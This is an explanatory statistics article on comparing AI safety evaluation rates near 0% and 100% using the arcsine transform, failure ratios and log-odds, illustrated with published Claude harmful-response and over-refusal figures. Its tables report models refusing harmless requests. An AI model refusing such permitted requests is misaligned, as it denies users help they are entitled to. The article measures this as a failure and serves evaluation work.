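# Using the arcsine transform to compare refusal and harmful-output rates near 0% or 100%

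## What safety evaluations report, and why rates near 0% and 100% are hard to compare

The arcsine transform replaces a proportion p with 2 arcsin(√p) so that the random error in a measured rate is about the same size whether the true rate is 1% or 50%. Companies that build large language models publish many of their safety results as proportions, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model handled safely or the share of innocent requests that it refused. Many of these figures are now within a few points of 0% or 100%, where a gap of one percentage point can be a big change in behaviour or just noise, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. Possible remedies include the arcsine transform, ratios of failure rates, log-odds and exact calculations from the raw counts.

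### How a refusal evaluation runs

An evaluator collects a set of harmful requests, which the model should decline or redirect to something safe, and a set of harmless requests on similarly sensitive subjects, which it should answer. For example, the harmful set might include a request for help with poisoning someone, and the harmless set a parent's question about which household products are poisonous. A grader then labels each of the model's responses as right or wrong for its set. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

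Evaluators use the harmful set to measure the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave no harmful help. They use the harmless set to measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refused. They need both rates because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests but is useless.

A good model has a high harmless response rate and a low over-refusal rate, so reading them together can be confusing. The failure rate is the share of responses that are wrong for their request set, so lower is better for both sets. On harmful requests it equals 100% minus the harmless response rate, and on harmless requests it equals the over-refusal rate. Suppose one model gives harmful help on 5 of 1,000 harmful requests and a rival does so on 10. Their harmless response rates are 99.5% and 99.0%, which most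 readers would call a tie. The same results give failure rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, which make the rival look twice as bad.

### The binomial model and the usual interval

A measured rate is an estimate. A new batch of requests of the same kind would give a slightly different rate, and so might rerunning the same batch, because language models' outputs are usually partly random.

The standard way to put a size on this wobble is the binomial model. It treats each of the n requests as an independent trial with the same probability p of failure. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The score for one request then has mean p and variance p − p², or p(1 − p), because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

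standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true rate p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the measured rate in its place. The usual 95% interval is then the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. This interval relies on two approximations, using the measured rate for p and treating the estimate's distribution as normal. Both work well when a set contains many failures and many passes, but safety evaluations of a good model rarely produce many failures.

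Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a harmless response rate of 99.5% has the same standard error as a failure rate of 0.5%. The standard error is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With 1,000 requests, the standard errors are as follows.

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Standard error (points) | 1.96 standard errors (points) | Standard error as a share of the rate |
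|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.58 | 3.10 | 3% |
| 20% | 200 | 1.26 | 2.48 | 6% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 9% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 14% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 22% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 31% |

As the rate falls from 50% to 1%, the standard error shrinks by a factor of five in percentage points but grows by a factor of ten relative to the rate. When failures are rare, the relative standard error in the last column is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so it depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of requests. Ten failures give a standard error of about a third of the failure rate, whether they occur in 1,000 requests or 100,000.

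### A set of published rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 has two tables of this kind. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes alongside a model. This one dates from September 2026, and Anthropic announced a successor model that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other developers run similar programmes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on "safe completions" that includes evaluations with challenging prompts.

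The Claude tables cover single-turn tests, which have one request and one response. Both request sets span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through the API, its developer interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Where possible, it also tested the model on claude.ai, the consumer product, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. The rates for Fable 5.1 do not reflect the effect of additional production safeguards such as real-time monitoring.

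| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 0% | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 0.34% (± 0.06%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 0.47% (± 0.08%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15%) | 0.59% (± 0.05%) | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 1.54% (± 0.10%) |
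| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 0.01% (± 0.01%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) | 0.59% (± 0.08%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 0.03% (± 0.02%) | not available there | not available there |

A failure in the harmful columns is not always serious. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative" and gives the example of a response in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. The illegal substances area accounts for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API.

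Anthropic's account of the single-turn tests doesn't define the ± or give the number of requests. If the ± is 1.96 binomial standard errors, an assumption that may be wrong, a reader can estimate the number of responses as 1.96² × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the ±, where p is the reported rate. For harmful requests on the API, this gives about 53,000 responses for Opus 5 and 55,000 for Sonnet 5, against 26,000 for Fable 5 and 27,000 for Mythos 5. The two-to-one ratio would fit Anthropic's practice of pooling responses with and without "thinking" (reasoning the model writes before it answers) when users can choose either setting, and using only responses with thinking when they can't.

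Fable 5.1 does not fit the pattern. Its bar of 0.73 points on the API corresponds to only about 3,600 responses, while its bar of 0.08 points on claude.ai corresponds to about 28,000. Perhaps Anthropic ran far fewer requests for the API cell, or computed the bar differently. The table has no accompanying explanation, so the 0.73-point bar, the widest in the table, is hard to interpret.

The request sets also change between system cards. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 on claude.ai. By September, the same model's rate was 99.54%. Its failure rate had fallen by more than two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, a change many times larger than either error bar. Anthropic attributes differences like this to "routine evaluation updates". Rates are worth comparing, on any scale, only if they come from the same version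 of a test.

### Missing error bars and impossible ones

Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on the API is reported as 0%, with no ± after it. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero here, because p(1 − p) is zero when the measured rate p is zero, though this doesn't explain the decision to leave the margin blank. Taken literally, an interval with no width means the model certainly never refuses a harmless request of this kind, which no finite test could show. A model that refuses one harmless request in 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 of them without a refusal. The standard error is also zero at 100%, the rate Anthropic reports, again with no ±, for three of the five models on harmful child-safety requests on the API.

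A few failures are enough to give the error bar a nonzero width again, but it can then extend below 0% or above 100%. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%). The lower end of that interval is −0.01%, which is impossible for a rate. The September 2026 card has the same problem near 100%. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the child-safety requests was 99.90% (± 0.15%), so the upper end of the interval is 100.05%.

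These problems occur whenever a test records very few failures. The lower end of the usual interval falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate, when there is at least one failure but fewer than 3.84 × (1 − p), where p is the measured failure rate. For any test of realistic size, that means one, two or three failures. With no failures, the interval has no width. With four or more, its lower end stays above zero, but the interval can still be inaccurate. Statisticians have better intervals for small counts.

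The published bars may not all come from this formula. In the 2025 addendum, Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate of 0.01% (± 0.07%) for Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking. A non-zero rate requires at least one refusal, so under the plain binomial formula a rate that rounds to 0.01% cannot have a bar wider than about ± 0.03 points. Anthropic presumably used another method, such as averaging over groups of requests or a different kind of interval.

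The July 2026 card does give counts for one test, in which Anthropic ran 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections. It reported the single-turn results without error bars. Fable 5 scored 99.33% on harmful requests on the API, and the other four models scored 100%. With 300 requests, 99.33% is 298 passes, two short of a perfect score. The usual interval around Fable 5's failure rate would be 0.67% plus or minus 0.92 points, which again extends below zero. Opus 5's over-refusal rate of 0.17% is smaller than one in 300, but it matches one refusal in 600 responses, 300 with thinking and 300 without. In both cases the count is more informative than the percentage.

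### The complaint about percentage points

Developers mostly describe gaps between models as raw differences, subtracting one rate from another to get percentage points. For example, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was "almost two percentage points below" that of Opus 5. Critics object that the same raw difference can represent very different proportional changes. A one-point fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the failures, while a one-point fall from 51% to 50% removes about one failure in fifty.

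The published tables show that comparing failure rates by ratio instead of by difference can change which gap looks larger. On the API, Fable 5.1 fails on 5.33% of harmful requests and Opus 5 on 3.66%, so Fable 5.1 fails about one and a half times as often, a gap of 1.67 points. On claude.ai the order reverses. Opus 5 fails on 1.46% and Fable 5.1 on 0.47%, a gap of only 0.99 points, but Opus 5 fails about three times as often. The choice of scale can also affect how results are described. When the harmless response rate rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported "slight improvements", although the failure rate had fallen by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

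Raw differences are useful because they show how many harmful responses a change prevents. Per 1,000 harmful requests, a fall from 51% to 50% and a fall from 2% to 1% each prevent ten, and someone who would have been affected by one of those responses has no reason to care about the starting rate. Statistical theory can't determine whether the second fall should count as a larger improvement, because that depends on what the comparison is for.

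Sampling noise depends on the rates being compared, so the size of a gap alone doesn't show whether it could be due to chance. Suppose two models each answer a separate set of 1,000 requests. The standard error of the difference between their rates is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Near 50% this is 2.24 points, so a one-point gap is less than half a standard error, too small to suggest a real difference. For measured rates of 2% and 1% it is 0.54 points, so the same gap is 1.84 standard errors, just short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

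The complaint about raw differences has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is that raw differences understate the importance of changes near 0% and 100%, which the failure ratio addresses directly. The second is that a difference of one percentage point provides different amounts of evidence at different points on the scale, which the arcsine transform addresses.

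## How the arcsine transform works

In percentage points, a measured rate near 50% is noisier than one near 0% or 100%. The arcsine transform evens out the noise by stretching the two ends of the scale, where measured rates vary least. The amount of stretching follows from the standard error formula and a little calculus.

### Deriving the scale

Write p for a model's true failure rate and p̂ for the rate measured on n requests. Under the binomial model, the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n. Now replace every rate with some smooth function of it, f. When p̂ lands close to p, a straight line is a good stand-in for the curve between them:

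f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p) × (p̂ − p)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the function at p. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

variance of f(p̂) ≈ f′(p)² × p(1 − p)/n

Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. *The Theory and Application of Transformation in Statistics* (Kanjo, 1962), a master's thesis that reviews the early work on such transforms, uses it to derive the arcsine. The aim is to find a transform whose slope makes p cancel out of the variance. A slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)) does this, because multiplying the variance p(1 − p)/n by the square of that slope leaves 1/n.

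To get from the slope to the function, integrate the slope from 0 to p. The substitution p = sin²u makes this easy. It turns √(p(1 − p)) into sin u cos u, and dp into 2 sin u cos u du, so everything cancels except the 2. The integral is therefore 2u, and u is the angle whose sine is √p:

arcsine value = 2 arcsin(√p), with variance about 1/n

In radians, the arcsine value runs from 0 at a rate of 0% to π at 100%. Squaring the sine of half the arcsine value converts it back into a rate.

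An example with 1,000 requests shows the cancellation. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.0158 and the slope is 2. At 1%, the standard error is 0.00315 and the slope is 10.05. In both cases, the standard error times the slope is 0.0316, which is 1/√1,000.

The transform can also be explained without calculus, using a half-circle of radius 1 drawn above a ruler marked from 0% at the left end to 100% at the right. The arcsine value of a rate is the distance along the curve from the 0% end to the point directly above that rate. The curve is almost vertical near the ends and nearly flat at the top, so a small step along the ruler covers much more of the curve near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The height of the curve above a rate p is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is proportional to the standard error of the measured rate.

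These results depend on treating the curve as straight over the range where p̂ is likely to fall, which is harder to justify near zero because the slope there grows without limit. Kanjo worked out the next term of the approximation. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 1%, or ten expected failures, it adds about 4% to the mean squared error of the arcsine value. That increase is harmless, but with only a few expected failures the variance is no longer close to constant. The curve's bend also introduces a small bias, so the arcsine value of the measured rate differs on average from that of the true rate by about −(1 − 2p)/(4n√(p(1 − p))). In the same example, this is −0.0025, about 8% of a standard error.

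The transform relies on the binomial variance formula, so it suits only some kinds of percentage. Kanjo restricted it to percentages based on counts out of a known number, such as the share of sown seeds that germinated, and excluded others, such as the sugar content of a root. A refusal rate meets this restriction, but an average of harmfulness scores between 0 and 1 usually doesn't, and its variance may be far from p(1 − p)/n.

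The derivation also requires only that the variance be constant. According to Kanjo's summary, M. S. Bartlett, a British statistician who did much of the early work on transforms, also wanted an ideal scale to have normally distributed values, a plain average that is an efficient estimate, and real effects that add up. A scale chosen for constant variance may or may not have these other properties. The mathematics also doesn't make equal steps on the arcsine scale equally important to the people a model might harm.

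### Comparing two models

The difference between two arcsine values is called Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

If the two models answered separate, independent samples of n₁ and n₂ requests, the variances add, and the standard error of the measured h is

standard error of h = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

This formula depends only on the sample sizes, not on the failure rates. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, consider this the main advantage of arcsine scales, because sample sizes are usually fixed and known. An evaluator can therefore calculate the standard error of h before running any requests. It is 0.045 for two sets of 1,000 requests and 0.082 for two sets of 300.

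When the samples differ in size, the standard error of h depends mostly on the smaller one. For example, *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used h to compare how often 4,750 students in the United States and 1,016 in South Africa got each question of a physics test right. The formula gives a standard error of 0.035 for each question. More American students would hardly have reduced it, because the South African sample alone contributes 0.031.

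The table shows h for three changes of one percentage point, with 1,000 separate requests for each model. The last two columns divide each difference by its standard error, treating the rates shown as the measured rates.

| Change in failure rate | Arcsine values | h | h in standard errors | Raw difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 50% | 1.591 and 1.571 | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
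| 2% to 1% | 0.284 and 0.200 | 0.083 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 1% to 0% | 0.200 and 0 | 0.200 | 4.48 | 3.18 |

The same one-point change gives an h four times as large at 2% as at 51%, and ten times as large at 1%. In the first two rows, though, the arcsine and the raw difference give almost exactly the same strength of evidence, because the standard error of the raw difference changes with each pair of rates, while that of h stays the same. So the transform adds little as a test for an evaluator who already calculates a proper standard error for the raw difference. Its advantage is that values of h can be compared directly, because with equal sample sizes a larger h always means stronger evidence. The two methods give different results in the last row because one model had no failures, which neither approximation handles well.

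Some texts leave out the factor of 2. Lin and Xu define the transform as arcsin(√p), whose variance is 1/(4n), a quarter as large. Either version works if the evaluator uses it throughout, but mixing them doubles or halves the result. For the change from 2% to 1%, dividing h by the standard error for the version without the 2 gives 3.73 standard errors instead of 1.87, which makes an inconclusive result look conclusive. The opposite mix gives 0.93, which makes the evidence look much weaker than it is.

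The size of h is the same whether the evaluator counts failures or passes. The arcsine value of 1 − p is π minus the arcsine value of p, so switching from one to the other changes only the sign of h. For example, the API failure rates of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, 5.33% and 3.66%, give an h of 0.081, and their harmless response rates, 94.67% and 96.34%, give −0.081. The ratio of the rates, however, is 1.46 for failures and 0.98 for passes, so a reader shown only the pass ratio would think the models nearly identical.

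### Square roots near zero

For a small angle, the sine and the angle are nearly equal, so near zero

2 arcsin(√p) ≈ 2√p

The approximation is very accurate at the low failure rates that matter in safety evaluations. At 1% it gives 0.2000, against a true value of 0.2003, and even at 10% it underestimates by less than 2%. For two low failure rates p₁ and p₂, h is therefore about 2(√p₁ − √p₂).

This places h between the raw difference and the failure ratio. If two low failure rates are both divided by 100, the raw difference shrinks by a factor of 100, h shrinks by a factor of about 10, and the ratio stays the same. Halving the failure rate therefore gives a smaller h when the rate is already low. A fall from 20% to 10% has an h of 0.284, a fall from 2% to 1% has an h of 0.083, and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% has an h of 0.026.

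The arcsine transform may disappoint someone who uses it because percentage points hide progress near zero, since the distance left to zero shrinks on the arcsine scale too. A model that fails on 0.2% of requests has an arcsine value of 0.089, so even eliminating every failure would give an h of only 0.089. To match the h of a fall from 2% to 1%, this model would have to cut its failure rate 220-fold, to about one in 110,000. However, a fall from 1% to zero has an h of 0.200, almost the same as a fall from 60% to 50%, which prevents ten times as many failures.

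Both results make sense if h measures how easy a difference is to detect. With equal numbers of requests and low failure rates, h divided by its standard error is about √2 × (√x₁ − √x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of failures, so it doesn't depend separately on the number of requests. Twenty failures against ten gives 1.85, while two against one gives 0.59. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is hard to detect in 1,000 requests per model because it is a difference of one failure. With 10,000 requests per model, the same fall would be twenty failures against ten, which is as strong as the evidence for a fall from 2% to 1% in 1,000.

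The published Claude rates illustrate the compromise. On harmful requests, the raw gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 was larger on the API, but the failure ratio was larger on claude.ai. The arcsine difference, h, is also larger on claude.ai, but only by 30% (0.105, compared with 0.081 on the API).

### From genetics to power analysis

The transform began in genetics. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) describes how R. A. Fisher studied the way chance alone changes the frequency p of a gene variant from one generation to the next. In a population of n adults, each with two copies of the gene, the next generation is like a sample of 2n copies. The variance of the new frequency is p(1 − p)/(2n), and its dependence on p complicated Fisher's equations. To remove that dependence, Fisher replaced p with an angle θ, defined by cos θ = 1 − 2p. This is the same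 half-circle angle as before, equal to 2 arcsin(√p), and its variance is about 1/(2n) for any p.

Fisher also made a mistake that is easy to repeat. As Charlesworth explains, Fisher's equation assumed that the average change in θ between generations was zero. Chance leaves the average of p unchanged, but because the curve bends, it shifts the average of θ slightly. The same bias affects a measured failure rate. It is minor in a single evaluation, but Fisher followed the frequency over many generations, so the shifts added up. He did not correct the formula until 1930.

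Fourteen years after Fisher's paper, Bartlett took up the transform for agricultural research, at the suggestion of another statistician, Frank Yates. Researchers wanted to use the analysis of variance, a method for judging whether several groups differ by more than chance, on percentages such as the share of seeds that germinated. The method assumes that every observation has the same error variance, but raw percentages don't have equal error variances. Fitting a binomial model directly takes many rounds of calculation, which was slow by hand. Looking up each percentage in a table of angles was quick, and researchers could then apply the analysis of variance to the angles.

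The biologist C. I. Bliss recommended the transform in 1938, mainly for percentages based on 100 or more individuals. He reported Bartlett's finding that with only ten individuals, the variance still depended on p after the transform, though no more than it did for the original percentages. According to Kanjo, Bartlett replaced results of exactly 0% with 1/(4n) and results of exactly 100% with 1 − 1/(4n). A model with no failures in 1,000 requests then gets an arcsine value of 0.032, which is one standard error above the scale's minimum of zero.

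A more systematic remedy is to adjust every count, so that results of zero need no special rule. Anscombe (1948), in *The Transformation of Poisson, Binomial and Negative-Binomial Data*, looked for the constants that make the variance most nearly constant. For x failures in n requests, the count-corrected arcsine is

2 arcsin(√((x + 3/8)/(n + 3/4))), with variance about 1/(n + 1/2)

The best constant depends on the purpose. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, used early-season baseball records to predict how often players would hit later in the season. For those predictions, the right average mattered more than the most stable variance, and Brown showed that adding 1/4 to the failures and 1/2 to the requests (hits and attempts, in baseball) controls the bias best. Brown also omitted the factor of 2 from the transform, so the variances in that paper are a quarter as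 large.

Freeman and Tukey (1950), in *Transformations Related to the Angular and the Square Root*, took another route and combined two arcsines, one for x failures and one for x + 1. Their double arcsine is

arcsin(√(x/(n + 1))) + arcsin(√((x + 1)/(n + 1))), with variance about 1/(n + 1/2)

They found that the true variance stays within 6% of this figure in almost all cases with at least one expected failure. The double arcsine is popular for pooling results from several studies, but it has its own faults there. Some authors halve the sum to put it on the scale without the factor of 2, which gives a variance of 1/(4n + 2). The abstract of the 1950 paper mixes the two conventions, giving the variance of the sum in radians but the variance of the halved sum in degrees, 821/(n + 1/2).

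When failures are rare and both models have answered the same number of requests, Freeman and Tukey offer a shortcut that uses only the failure counts. For a count x, the quantity √x + √(x + 1) has a variance of about 1, so the difference between two independent models has a standard error of about √2. With 20 failures against 10, the difference is 9.05 − 6.48 = 2.58, or 1.82 standard errors, close to the 1.87 from the plain arcsine.

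These corrections hardly matter once both models have ten or more failures, but they matter a lot when one model has no failures. The table shows h for two pairs of results, with 1,000 requests per model.

| Version of the arcsine | h for 20 failures against 10 | h for 10 failures against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| Bartlett's replacement for 0% | 0.083 | 0.169 |
| Count-corrected, Brown's constants | 0.083 | 0.171 |
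| Count-corrected, Anscombe's constants | 0.082 | 0.165 |
| Double arcsine (sum) | 0.082 | 0.174 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen established the modern use of the difference between two arcsine values, called h, in a 1988 handbook on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. He wanted a measure for which equal differences are equally easy to detect, so that one table of sample sizes could serve for every pair of rates. One of the handbook's examples compares rates of 65% and 45% in one study with rates of 25% and 5% in another. The raw difference is 20 points in both studies, but with 46 people in each group and the usual 5% significance level, the chance of detecting it is 48% in the first and 82% in the second. The values of h are 0.40 and 0.60, respectively.

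Computers have since removed much of the original need for the transform. Lin and Xu point out that software can now fit models directly to the binomial counts, without converting the rates to a scale where the noise is roughly normal. They recommend such models for combining several studies, but still find arcsine scales useful for presenting the results of individual studies.

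## Choosing a scale: raw differences, failure ratios, log-odds and the arcsine

An evaluator can measure the gap between two failure rates by subtracting them, dividing them, comparing their log-odds or computing h. Each method suits a different purpose. For the rates Anthropic published in September 2026, the choice of method changes which of two gaps looks larger and, in one case, which model has the better average.

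### What each scale measures

The raw difference is the right scale for counting failures, because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the number that switching models would prevent. Its reciprocal is the number of requests per extra failure, which medical researchers call the number needed to treat. On the API, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests was 1.67 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 5's, or one extra harmful response per 60 harmful requests.

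The failure ratio measures proportional change, so it suits someone who wants to know whether a new training method halved the failures. It should be reported with the starting rate. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a handbook for medical reviewers, that a ratio of 0.75 could be a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. Because the ratio of passes differs from the ratio of failures, their rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which for a good model is failure.

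The odds of failure are the failures divided by the passes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds suit models in which several influences add up. For example, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) models how the chance of a correct response changes as the load on a language model grows. Each part of the load adds its own amount to the log-odds, and adding Δ multiplies the odds by e^Δ.

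When failures are rare, the odds almost equal the failure rate, so the difference in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the failure ratio. At higher rates, the two measures can differ widely. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that attaching a blank image to harmless requests raised one model's over-refusal rate from 50.3% to 77.6%. The rate grew by a factor of 1.5 but the odds grew by a factor of 3.4, so mistaking the odds ratio for the ratio of rates would suggest that refusals had more than tripled.

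The arcsine scale measures differences in units of sampling noise. An arcsine value has a standard error of about 1/√n, so an h of 0.1 equals one standard error for a rate measured on 100 requests and ten for a rate measured on 10,000. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal states, reports h with a 95% interval based on this standard error. With 1,000 items in each group, the interval would be h ± 0.088 whatever the rates.

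Measuring a gap relative to the noise also lets researchers compare yes-or-no results with other kinds of result. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports arcsine differences for yes-or-no outcomes and paired standardised mean differences for continuous scores on matched pairs. A paired standardised mean difference is the average difference within pairs divided by the spread of those differences.

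The scales differ mainly in how much they stretch the region near zero. The table gives each scale's slope, which is how much its value changes for a small change in the failure rate. The table represents the failure ratio by the logarithm of the failure rate, because subtracting the logarithms of two rates gives the logarithm of their ratio.

| Scale | Slope at 50% | Slope at 1% | Stretch at 1% compared with 50% |
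|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arcsine value | 2 | 10.05 | 5 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 101 | 25 |
| Logarithm of the failure rate | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The slope of the arcsine is the square root of the slope of the log-odds, which makes it the geometric mean of the slopes of the raw rate and the log-odds. Log-odds stretch the ends so much that the noise is largest there, whereas on the raw scale it is smallest there. According to Lin and Xu, the variance of a measured log-odds is 1/x + 1/(n − x) for x failures in n requests. With 1,000 requests, the standard error is 0.06 at a rate of 50%, 0.32 at 1% and 1.0 at 0.1%.

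### Two gaps between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

The harmless response rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 show how much the choice of scale matters. The table converts these rates to failure rates and gives the gap between the two models on all four scales.

| | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 failure rate | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 failure rate | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Model with fewer failures | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
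| Raw difference (points) | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Failure ratio, higher over lower | 1.46 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| h | 0.081 | 0.105 |

Only the raw difference makes the API gap the larger. On the log-odds scale, the claude.ai gap is nearly three times the API gap.

The two gaps favour different models, so the model that comes out ahead on average depends on the scale. If a buyer gives the API and claude.ai equal weight and averages the two gaps, Opus 5 leads by 0.34 points on the raw scale. Fable 5.1 leads on the other three scales, with a geometric average failure rate about a third lower than that of Opus 5. On the arcsine scale, however, its average lead is only h = 0.012, which is close to a tie. All of these calculations are correct, but the raw average describes a service that receives equal numbers of harmful requests through both channels, while the ratio average describes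 the typical proportional advantage of one model over the other.

The order is also less certain on some scales than on others. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's API rate an unusually wide margin of ±0.73 points. If the true failure rate were 6.06%, the top of that range, h on the API would be 0.112, which is higher than h on claude.ai. If it were 4.60%, the bottom of the range, the raw difference on the API would be only 0.94 points, which is smaller than the one on claude.ai. The ratio and the log-odds gap keep the same order across the whole range.

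### Over-refusal in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

h and the failure ratio can disagree about which gap is larger, although the first example might suggest that h is just a milder version of the ratio. They disagree on the over-refusal rates of Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Opus 5 refused fewer harmless requests on both the API and claude.ai, so the two measures disagree only about the size of its lead.

| | API | claude.ai |
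|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 over-refusal rate | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 over-refusal rate | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Raw difference (points) | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Failure ratio | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| h | 0.094 | 0.112 |

This time the claude.ai gap is larger than the API gap by both h and the raw difference, but smaller by the ratio and the log-odds. Sonnet 5 refused more than six times as often as Opus 5 on the API, but both rates are so low that the square roots in h are close together. An evaluator who wants to report proportional progress should therefore compute the ratio rather than use the arcsine, even though both stretch the scale near zero.

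At very low rates, the ratio can depend on rounding. Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API, and Claude Mythos 5 refused 0.03%. The ratio of these rounded rates is 3, but the unrounded rates could give anything from 1.7 to 7. The difference in h is tiny across that whole range, between 0.007 and 0.023. Anthropic describes the two as one model released with two levels of safeguards, so a threefold difference in behaviour would be surprising.

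### Whether raw differences mislead

Critics of the raw difference are right that readers can misjudge it, especially when developers quote harmless response rates. The API rates of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5, 94.67% and 97.09%, both look high, but Fable 5.1, the newer model, failed 1.8 times as often. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the single-turn safety results "a little worse" but "basically fine". That may be fair, given Anthropic's conservative grading, but a reader who saw only the raw difference would have little reason to check.

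The largest possible raw improvement also shrinks as models get better. A model that fails on 0.5% of requests can improve by at most half a percentage point, so even eliminating all its failures would look like less progress than a one-point change in a model that fails half the time. A developer who ranked safety projects by percentage points gained would keep choosing the areas with the highest failure rates. That could be the right policy if all failures are equally bad, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a safety technique works.

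The case for raw differences is that only they track the number of harmful outputs. If a service receives a million harmful requests a year, similar to those in the test, each percentage point cut from the harmful-output rate prevents about 10,000 harmful outputs a year.

| Fall in failure rate | Harmful responses prevented | Failure ratio | Log-odds gap | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 50% | 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
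| 20% to 10% | 100,000 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.284 |
| 2% to 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.083 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.026 |

The last three rows have the same ratio and similar log-odds gaps, but the numbers of harmful responses prevented differ by a factor of 100. A fall from 54.2% to 50% would have the same h as the fall from 2% to 1% but would prevent about 42,000 harmful responses instead of 10,000. The number prevented is the figure that matters to anyone responsible for the consequences, at least when the failures are about equally serious.

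Counting harm this way requires the number of harmful requests on each platform as well as the rates, and that number can't be worked out from published test rates. Per million harmful requests, Fable 5.1 would give 16,700 more harmful responses than Opus 5 on the API and 9,900 fewer on claude.ai. The claude.ai gap is smaller in percentage points, but it would involve more harmful responses if the API received fewer than 59% as many harmful requests as claude.ai.

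The complaint is right about presentation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that raw differences measure the wrong thing. A raw difference leaves out the proportional change, and reporting both failure rates supplies it without any transform.

### Carrying an effect from one model to another

Despite the case for counting, raw differences can give impossible results when an evaluator uses a change seen in one model to predict the change in another. Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests was 4.86 percentage points lower on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than on the API. Subtracting 4.86 points from Opus 5's API rate of 3.66% predicts a failure rate of −1.20% on claude.ai. Higgins and colleagues similarly warn that a ten-point reduction in risk makes no sense for a group of patients whose risk is only 7%.

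The other three scales don't predict a negative rate. Carrying over the ratio or the change in log-odds predicts that Opus 5 would fail on about 0.32% of harmful requests on claude.ai, and carrying over the arcsine change predicts 0.08%. The actual rate was 1.46%, so all four predictions were poor. Safety instructions apparently helped Fable 5.1 much more than Opus 5, and changing the scale doesn't make the two effects equal.

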